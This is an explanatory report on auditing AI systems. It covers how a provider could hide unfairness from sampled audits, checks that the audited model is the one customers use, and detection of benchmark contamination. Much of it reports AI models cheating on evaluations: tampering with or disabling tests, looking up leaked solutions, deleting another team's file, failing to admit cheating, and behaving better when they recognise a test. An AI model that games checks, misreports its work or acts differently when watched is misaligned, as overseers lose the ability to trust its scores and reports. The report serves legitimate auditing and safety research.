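The lender now has to change answers without knowing which ones the regulator will see. It also has to allow for bad luck, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full 2,000 answers do. The researchers' main theorem says that the lender passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

(true gap − tolerance + γ) × size of the smaller group in the candidate set

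answers, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the sample).

Suppose the lender wants a 95% chance of passing, so δ is 0.05. The smaller group has 200 people in the sample and 1,000 in the candidate set, and γ is about 0.209. To hide an excess of 0.01, the lender would have to change about 220 answers (0.219 × 1,000), compared with two in an ordinary audit. With five verification queries and q = 0.8, the chance of catching the lender rises from 2% to 37%.

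This comparison overstates the protection. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the lender to pass, but fewer may also be enough. A tighter version in the paper reduces the 220 to 198.

In this example, the theorem also applies only if the tolerance is above about 0.21, because the lender must bring the gap down to the tolerance minus 0.209, and the size of a gap can't be less than zero. An audit that accepted a difference of 21 percentage points between men and women would be very lenient. At a tolerance of 0.05, no number of changes would meet the condition.

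A lender willing to accept more risk of failing can change far fewer answers. Changing ten brings the gap among the 2,000 candidates down to exactly the tolerance, which gives the lender about an even chance of passing. Ten of 2,000 is 0.5%, the same share as two of 400, so the regulator is no more likely to catch the lender than before.

The table compares these cases. The third row uses a standard bell-curve approximation and applies when the model approves about half of each group and the tolerance is at least about 0.09.

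| Audit and the lender's aim | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, certain to pass | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Oblivious audit, even chance of passing | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Oblivious audit, 95% chance (approximation) | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 16% |
| Oblivious audit, 95% chance (theorem) | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |

A larger candidate set doesn't make detection more likely, because the chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed. With 20,000 candidates and the same sample of 400, the theorem would require more changes, about 2,200, but that is still 11% of the answers.

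The share rises only because the lender has to allow for an unlucky sample. In this example, chance moves the measured gap by about 4.5 percentage points in a typical sample. This affects honest lenders too, and one whose true gap is exactly at the tolerance would fail about half the time. At a tolerance of 0.05, a lender with a true gap of 0.06 would pass about 40% of the time without changing anything. A larger sample would make the audit more accurate, but a cheat would also need fewer extra changes to be safe.

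The protocol prevents the lender from being certain of passing. In an ordinary audit, two changes are enough to guarantee a pass. If the lender would lose its licence by failing, an even chance of passing isn't attractive, and each change it adds to make passing more certain also makes detection more likely.

The lender also knows all 2,000 candidates, which may let it defeat the verification queries. If the regulator checks answers through the public service after the audit, the lender can program the service to repeat the altered answers for those exact applications. Real customers would almost never submit one of them, so this would have very little effect on the lender's business.

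### Experiments on real data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets: records of credit card customers who may default, records of criminal defendants who may reoffend (COMPAS), and posts from one day on Twitter that may be hate speech (HateDay). In each experiment, the auditor sampled half the candidate set and the provider tried to hide half of its true gap. The table shows the chance of detection with 50 verification queries for five of the seven combinations of dataset and groups.

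| Data and groups | True gap | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 46% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers' conclusion that the protocol often roughly doubles the chance of detection follows from how they set up the comparison. The theorem's condition could not be met in any of the seven experiments, because it would have required a gap below zero. The researchers instead counted the answers the provider would have to change to remove the gap completely. The provider therefore hid half its gap in the ordinary audit and all of it in the oblivious one, which doubled the share of changed answers.

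A provider that wanted only the 80% chance of passing that the researchers assumed could often make fewer changes. For COMPAS and race, the bell-curve approximation gives about 94 changes instead of the 156 they counted. The chance of detection would then be about 75%, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit.

Detection is least likely on HateDay. Even with the protocol, 50 verification queries have less than a 3% chance of catching the provider, and the auditor would need about 1,200 for a 50% chance. The main reason is that the smaller language group makes up only 8% of HateDay's candidates, so the provider can close the gap between groups by changing 26 of 36,450 answers. The small size of the gap explains little, because the gap between married and unmarried credit card customers is nearly the same size and detection there is more than five times as likely.

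An auditor can fix this by choosing equal numbers from each group. In a balanced set, the provider would have to change about 0.4% of the answers to close HateDay's gap, and 50 verification queries would have about a 15% chance of catching it. The researchers recommend large, representative candidate sets and samples without severe imbalance. They also suggest asking for the smallest group's answers first, so the provider has to make any later changes in a larger group, where each one has less effect.

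### Whether the audited model is the one customers use

The oblivious protocol shows that the provider fixed its answers before it could know the sample, but not which model produced them. A provider could run a fairer model on all 2,000 candidates and keep the old one for its customers, and only the verification queries could reveal this.

According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a study of how Facebook's recommendations affect political polarisation drew criticism after others found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such a difference can undermine a study whether or not the company intended it.

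The most direct check is to send the same prompts through the audit interface and through ordinary customer accounts, then test whether the answers differ. A language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently twice, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the two interfaces behave differently. The auditor has to collect many answers from each interface and compare how often each kind appears. Gao and colleagues' *Model Equality Testing* takes this statistical approach.

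The number of answers an auditor needs depends on how much the two models differ. Suppose one model agrees to a risky request 60% of the time and the other 50%. About 390 answers from each interface would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rates differ by only one percentage point, the auditor needs about 39,000 from each.

A clear difference shows that the two interfaces behaved differently on those prompts, but not why. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, or released an update between the two tests. If the test finds no difference, one may still exist on other prompts or be too small to detect. And if the provider recognises the auditor's customer accounts, it can serve them the special model too.

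Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger evidence. They let a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. The provider first publishes a digest of its model. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the model matching the digest produced that answer from that question. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model, and the check fails if the provider used a different model.

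Researchers have applied the idea to audits in several ways. According to Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) designed proofs that a provider trained a decision tree fairly, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) designed an audit that reveals neither the model nor the data. Franzese and colleagues (2025) cover the data a model receives while in use, which is closer to what a customer needs to know. These methods require the provider's active cooperation and may need a lot of extra computation, most of which the provider usually does because producing a proof is much harder than checking one.

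Secure hardware can provide similar evidence without a mathematical proof for each answer. A protected area of a processor runs the model, and the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to run its model on suitable machines. Someone who broke the chip's protection could forge the statement.

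A proof or signed statement that covers only the auditor's questions doesn't show which model customers get. Customers would need the same evidence for their own answers, or someone would have to check a random sample of real traffic. A regulator would probably need legal powers to require either.

Even then, a single program can treat people differently. If the program receives the account number, it can contain a rule that gives the regulator's account more careful answers. Every proof would still be valid, because the same program produced all the answers. The auditor would also have to check what information the program receives about who is asking, and test whether changing that information changes the answers.

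## Models that exploit or recognise the test

A model can learn to exploit a test without anyone at the provider deciding that it should, whereas someone has to write a rule that gives better answers to the regulator's account.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A shortcut that fools the grader gets the same reward as honest work. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard programming tasks. In 980 it tries to do the work and succeeds 5% of the time, which gives 49 passes. In the other 20 it tampers with the tests, which works 90% of the time and gives 18 passes. Tampering makes up 2% of all attempts but 27% of the rewarded ones, so training will make it more common. The effect is strongest on hard tasks, where honest work is rarely rewarded.

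Graders often accept wrong work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests for 28.5% of them passed a repair known to be incorrect. Across 134 model submissions, pass rates were about 14 points higher on these tasks than on sound tasks of similar difficulty. Part of that difference may come from honest mistakes that the tests missed, rather than from shortcuts.

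Models can exploit even a reward for honesty. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to roll back one training run partly because its agents had learned to earn such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

### What CAISI found in its own records

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, searched its old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule. *Background*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, explains that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it.

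CAISI divides cheating into two classes. In solution contamination, the model finds information during the test that reveals the answer, rather than having trained on the answer beforehand. In grader gaming, the model produces something that scores well without doing the intended task. The table gives the share of all runs that succeeded through cheating.

| Benchmark | What models did | Class | Share of runs |
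|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

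These averages can hide large differences between models. All five successful cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which ran 498 tasks. Its rate was therefore 1%, five times the average for the five models.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the agency used three AI reviewers to check more transcripts than people could read. Each reviewer received the transcript, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. It rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept those with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported, which guards against false accusations. They didn't check all the transcripts that the reviewers had cleared, so the percentages are lower bounds.

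Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge solved, and that no guess worked. Several models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before grading.

A later study of Cybench, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), reported far more cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. CAISI's 0.3% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of all runs, including failures. In the later study, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the cheated passes, so about 15% of all runs were cheated passes. This is about fifty times CAISI's rate, but the models were different, and *Every Model Cheats* uses a broader definition of cheating that includes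 probing the test's infrastructure and failed attempts to cheat.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counted attempts to cheat, putting five models through 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

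### Full marks without doing the tasks

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how far exploits alone could raise a score by building an agent that attacks the benchmark instead of attempting the tasks. The agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

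The team has also reported 45 working exploits in 13 benchmarks. Its software searched these benchmarks for flaws and often found several in one. The count of eight covers the benchmarks for which the team reported how high a score the exploits could reach, and it includes SWE-bench Verified, which is not among the 13.

The design flaws were mostly basic. Some benchmarks ran the agent's work in the same environment as the grader, with no barrier between them. Others left the correct answers where the agent could read them, or checked that a required part existed but not that it worked.

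The Berkeley results show how much a score could be inflated, but they don't show that any provider's published score is false. The team built its agent to look for flaws, whereas an ordinary model would have to come across one while attempting the task. Benchmark designers can test their benchmarks with the same kind of agent before release, since an agent that does none of the work should score close to zero.

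### A sudden rise at Poolside

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that builds coding models, ran into this problem during training. One Monday in 2026, staff found that a version of its Laguna M.1 model had gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over the weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The staff were suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped.

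SWE-Bench Pro gave the model project files that included each project's later history, which contained the repair itself, and the model had learned to look up the repair there. Poolside removed that history.

When staff then read samples of the model's work, they found it searching for the same repairs elsewhere, including GitHub, web archives and package registries. Blocking GitHub helped on this family of benchmarks, but other parts of the test needed GitHub to install software. Many tasks can't run without internet access, and looking things up online is part of a programmer's job.

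Some cases were hard to classify. On a graphics task from another benchmark, the agent found a similar program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues consider this kind of search an important engineering skill and were unwilling to call it outright cheating.

Poolside also tried telling the model not to copy existing solutions, which reduced the behaviour but did not end it. The company is building AI judges to detect shortcuts, but these catch only the kinds staff already know about. Adams and colleagues give no corrected score, so it is unclear how much of the 20% was inflation.

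Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, reran SWE-bench Pro in a stricter setting that closed off several sources of leaked solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's loss. But the stricter setting may also have removed some legitimate help, so the losses may overstate how inflated the original scores were.

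### Two public measures of cheating

By the end of 2026, two organisations were publishing cheating rates for leading models. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs CheatBench. Gray Swan, a company that also tests models privately for AI developers, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker.

A typical CheatBench task combines an assignment that calls for honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and an act that counts as cheating. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. If the agent notices the clue and tries to read the file, that counts as cheating even if the attempt fails. The overall score is the average of ten categories. The sycophancy category works differently, measuring how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views or interests.

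*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for reward hacking, one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Each model is run through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

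Four models appear in both sets of results. The figures are percentages.

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 0.7 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 62.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 50.9 |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the tracker's exact figures. The range for GPT-6 Astra comes from Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026), which gives one range for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Models from these two companies have the seven lowest rates on the tracker. On CheatBench, rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 46% of the time, four times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cheated 72% of the time.

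GPT-6 Astra's results differ most between the two tests, probably because the tests measure different kinds of wrongdoing. Many CheatBench tasks test whether a model does its own work. Astra scored 100% on tedious calculations, where running code in an interview that forbids it counts as cheating, and 0% on software repair. Deleting another team's file is a different kind of fault, and a model prone to one might not be prone to the other.

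Instructions also affect how often models cheat. CheatBench mostly leaves the expectation of honest work implicit, as users usually do. When Phan and colleagues added reminders such as "Don't cheat!", cheating mostly fell, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being told to submit its own work. On Cybench, Kouremetis's strictest warning cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A test that spells out every prohibition may therefore understate cheating in ordinary use.

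CheatBench's figures changed soon after it appeared. On 22 September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gave a range from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The paper's range is 11.2% to 77.9%, mainly because it covers newer models. But Claude Fable 5.1 appears in both sets of results, and its rate in the paper, 46%, is below the earlier minimum, so the Center must also have changed the test or run it again. Quoted rates therefore need a date and version.

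Neither measure shows how far cheating raised a model's score on the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer by planting a shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not in the held-out part, then comparing the agent's results on the two. An agent that relied on the shortcut does worse on the held-out part, and the difference is a gaming gap.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes the results as mixed. AISI found no such pattern among the five models it tested and thinks training matters more than capability.

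### Training against a test of cheating

The Center for AI Safety has released CheatBench, so a developer could train its model on the tasks, rewarding it for leaving the planted files alone. As with public safety prompts, this would improve the product only if the model also avoided cheating in other situations.

CheatBench's results by category suggest that such restraint may not carry over from one kind of task to another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% in five categories but 62% in mathematical research, which accounts for more than half of its overall average. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and 100% of knowledge-work tasks. These figures show that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, though they don't show that either model trained on the test. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities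 they had planted.

Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If providers compete on these rates, auditors will need new scenarios to check whether the improvement is general, because a model might only have learned to recognise a planted clue and behave well when it finds one.

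### What a good result means when the model recognises the test

Suppose a model recognises 80% of audits and never cheats in those, but cheats in 30% of the audits it mistakes for real work. The auditor records a cheating rate of 6%. If the model mistakes only 5% of its real work for a test, customers will see a rate of 28.5%. The auditor couldn't use the audited rate alone to distinguish this model from one that cheats 6% of the time everywhere.

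A bad result can also be ambiguous, because a model may treat an obviously artificial or impossible task as a puzzle in which any solution is allowed. In one CheatBench chess task, the agent's stated goal was originally to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the goal was to show its ability against other players, and the cheating rate fell sharply.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic used this method in the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognise a test without writing so. Another method is to show a model a transcript afterwards and ask whether it looks real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5, when asked this,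 sometimes confidently labelled real use as a test.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave well. CheatBench agents cheated no less often in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. Claude Opus 5, after seven failed attempts to design a protein, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next action. The comparison between runs shows only a correlation. A tempting clue might make an agent both more suspicious and more likely to cheat, which could hide a restraining effect of suspicion.

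A developer can also train or instruct a model to underperform, so a low score on a test of dangerous capability does not prove that the model lacks that capability.

### Making a test look like ordinary work

Auditors can try to make tests harder to recognise. Petri, an automated auditor, uses one AI model to invent a situation and test another model in it. It normally makes up the instructions, tools and code for each test, and capable models can often tell that these are invented. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri a library of real instructions, tools and code to copy or adapt.

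The realism win rate measures how often an AI judge mistakes an audit for real use. The judge is shown one transcript of each and asked which is the test. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose wrongly in about 50% of pairs.

The researchers ran 50 audits on five coding scenarios. In each scenario, the model was told to fix a fault without changing the tests, but no correct repair could pass one of those tests. The real material raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but made no significant difference to how often the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

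This result doesn't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness. Even with the real material, the judge identified the audit about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. The tested model may also find an audit harder or easier to recognise than the judge does, because it sees only its own situation, while the judge can compare the audit with a real transcript.

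Realistic surroundings help less when the situation is unusual. In a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, adding the real material left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the material raised it to 19.3%. Genuine conversations with harmful requests also looked more like tests to the judge than ordinary coding sessions. Tests of rare and dangerous behaviour, which are often the most important, will therefore be the hardest to disguise.

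### What the provider knew

Responsibility for a score inflated by shortcuts depends on what the provider knew. The provider may have inflated the score deliberately, for example by rewarding the model for exploiting a known flaw in the grader. It may have noticed the shortcuts and published the score without correcting it. Or it may not have known about the shortcuts, because training produced the behaviour and nobody had read the transcripts.

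Poolside did not know about the exploit until that Monday. If staff had published the 64% after finding the cause, they would have been tolerating the exploit. Instead, they described it publicly and sent fixes to the benchmark's makers. An outsider who saw only the score could not have told these cases apart. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the provider's training records, transcripts and internal messages, including their dates.

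As warnings about cheating accumulate, developers have less excuse for not checking for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating, according to Kouremetis, although CAISI had already published its findings on that benchmark. Readers therefore cannot judge the score, though the missing audit does not show that Opus 4.6 cheated. CAISI encourages evaluators to consider using AI tools to review transcripts and to describe their review methods when they report results.

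## How to tell that a system was tuned to the test

An investigator outside the company rarely sees training data or internal messages. She usually has only a published score and some way to query the model. She can give the model a new test, look for traces of the old test in its output, or compare its scores across many benchmarks. These methods give only indirect evidence of gaming, so she has to rule out other explanations for the results. She also has to check separately that the model she queries is the one customers use.

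### A fresh test built to match the old one

GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, had been public since 2021, and by mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on both GSM8K and GSM1k, a matching test written by people for the study.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and wrote new ones without using language models. Each new problem had to take a set number of steps to solve, and the mix of step counts roughly matched GSM8K's. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. That cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a quality audit cut them to 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than in GSM8K, and models make more mistakes with large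 numbers, so the researchers discarded problems until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible, which left 1,205.

They also used people to check whether the new problems (GSM1k) matched the old ones (GSM8K). Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four old and one new, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. With so few people, that difference is well within chance, and the test can't rule out a modest difference in difficulty either way.

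Models of almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none of it. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and is 8 in the current version. Phi and Mistral stand out in both versions, so the pattern across families is more reliable than the size of the largest drop.

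A model whose score drops may still be able to do maths. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

A model whose score does not drop on new problems may still have been trained on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of the leading models may have filtered their training data more carefully, or that these models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

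These results describe models that are now obsolete. The researchers also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which developers could train on it too.

### Chance and difficulty

Suppose a model scores 85% on a known test of 1,300 items and 78% on a fresh one of 1,200. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,300 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0155,

or about 1.6 points. The 7-point gap is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. With 200 items in each test, the standard error is 3.9 points and the same gap is only about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time. An investigator who runs the smaller test on 50 honest models should expect to find three or four like it.

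The calculation rules out luck in the choice of items, but not a difference in difficulty between the two tests. The people who rebuilt ImageNet accidentally made their test harder, even though they followed the original procedure. Auditors can check for this by running both tests on a reference model whose training ended before the known test was written. If that model also does worse on the fresh test, the fresh test is probably harder.

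If the reference model scores 60% on the known test and 57% on the fresh one, difficulty accounts for 3 of the suspect model's 7 points, leaving 4. The reference model's scores are uncertain too, which raises the standard error to about 2.5 points, so the remaining gap is 1.6 standard errors. If the reference model had scored 60% on both tests, the full 7-point gap would remain, which is 2.8 standard errors. These figures assume that the noise in the two models' scores is independent. In practice, models tend to fail on the same items, which cancels some of the noise, and averaging several reference models reduces it further.

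The reference model should be about as capable as the suspect model. For GSM1k, the researchers used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before 2021, and found almost no difference between the tests. But both models are weak at maths, and a model that solves few problems on either test can't show much about which test is harder. No strong models predate the old benchmarks, but for a benchmark published this year, last year's models may be good enough.

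Even a well-matched fresh test such as GSM1k doesn't detect training on the test task, because that training raises scores on both the original test and the fresh one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method, which gives every model the same practice on the task before testing, is better suited to detecting it.

### A newer comparison

The newest comparison uses altered versions of familiar tasks rather than new ones. The DeepSWE benchmark has 113 programming tasks, written from scratch to limit contamination, according to Epoch AI. MaxxBench takes 89 of them and alters the requirements or the starting code. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues ran two models on both versions for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

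The drops are between 2 and 4 standard errors, depending on how similar repeated attempts at one task are, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks are simply more difficult. An extra requirement may make a task harder for anyone, and the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, as they would if difficulty were the cause. Qin and colleagues' comparison has no reference model. Testing a reasonably strong model that predates DeepSWE would help, as would measuring how long engineers need for each version.

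### Test items in the model's own output

It is stronger evidence of exposure when a model writes out test items that were not in its prompt. Qin and colleagues gave four base models a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, often wrote the next questions in the test set, in order, with their answers. One reproduced HumanEval problem included the original's misspelling, "examble".

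The researchers counted an item as recited only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of each test set that the model recited.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
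|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the last column probably understates its ability. Its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% because four-fifths of the items now score zero, and a model that had never seen them would presumably solve some. The recited items could have raised its average by at most the 16.6 points it lost.

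Recitation can occasionally mislead. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other without having memorized it. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited little else. The method also misses reworded items, and it requires a base model that the investigator can keep running past its answer. Companies that sell only a finished assistant usually don't provide one.

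If a system reproduces long runs of test items in their published order, this suggests that its training data contained a copy of the test file, not just scattered quotations. It doesn't show that anyone put the file there on purpose.

A more common test shows the model the first part of an item and checks whether it completes the rest. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this gives a false alarm, using seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American maths competition. The 2026 round took place after all seven models were released. No model completed a problem exactly when shown 40% or 60% of it. When shown 80%, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, mostly because AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n". A looser rule, accepting completions that largely overlap with the original, gave false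 alarms on 2.1% of problems even when the models saw only 60%.

Anand's remedy is to compare a model with models from other families. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the looser rule flagged 22.6% of items for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anand then kept only the flagged items that models from other families could not complete, which left 11.4%. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family, no more than 1.6% remained. Qwen2.5 therefore seems to have memorized parts of the test that the other models did not.

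A model that can't recite test problems may still have been trained on them, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a positive one. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given 60% of each problem. DeepSeek trained one of its R1-Distill models from that base, and the new model completes only 2.6%. It may still benefit somewhat from the earlier exposure even though it has lost the ability to recite the problems, although Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

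Investigators also look for traces of tuning in agents' transcripts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades computer tasks with hidden tests. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions give no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Ranges like these appear in textbooks, so the model could have guessed them. But when Qin and colleagues watched the model at work, an AI judge found that it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose experiment they were repeating, had also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule. The model kept following the old rule, whereas a sensible guess from the instructions would have changed with them.

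### Order, probability and planted marks

Other methods look for subtler evidence in the probabilities that a model assigns to text. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2024), Oren and colleagues tested whether a model favours the order in which a test's items were published. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the test should be no more likely to favour it than any other order. The investigator joins the items in the published order, measures the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, then does the same for many random orders. If the model has not seen the test, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 999 random ones.

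The investigator can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance, which few other detectors allow. Oren and colleagues' test could detect contamination in a model of only 1.4 billion parameters, using 1,000 items. But the false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed if the items were published in a meaningful order, such as from easy to hard. The test also misses items that the model learned individually or in a different order, and it needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

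Membership tests try to show whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Researchers often evaluated these tests on older texts that the model had seen and newer ones that it hadn't, so a test could succeed by distinguishing old texts from new ones. Once researchers correct for such differences, the tests do little better than guessing, according to studies that Anand cites.

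*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a move towards combining evidence from many texts. Suppose a detector flags 6% of the items that were in a model's training data and 5% of those that weren't. A flag on a single item is then almost no evidence that the model was trained on it, but with about 8,000 items of each kind, an investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Combining items doesn't remove bias, though. If the two sets differ in style or date, a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

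A benchmark's designer can make detection easier by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file before publication. Developers can search for the code and remove those files from their training data. If a model can complete the code, its training data almost certainly included it, because the chance of guessing 32 random characters is practically nil. That doesn't prove that the data included the test items, since a web page about the benchmark might quote the code alone. It is more likely that the check will miss a model trained on the test items, because people copy questions without the code, and a developer can delete the code but keep the questions.

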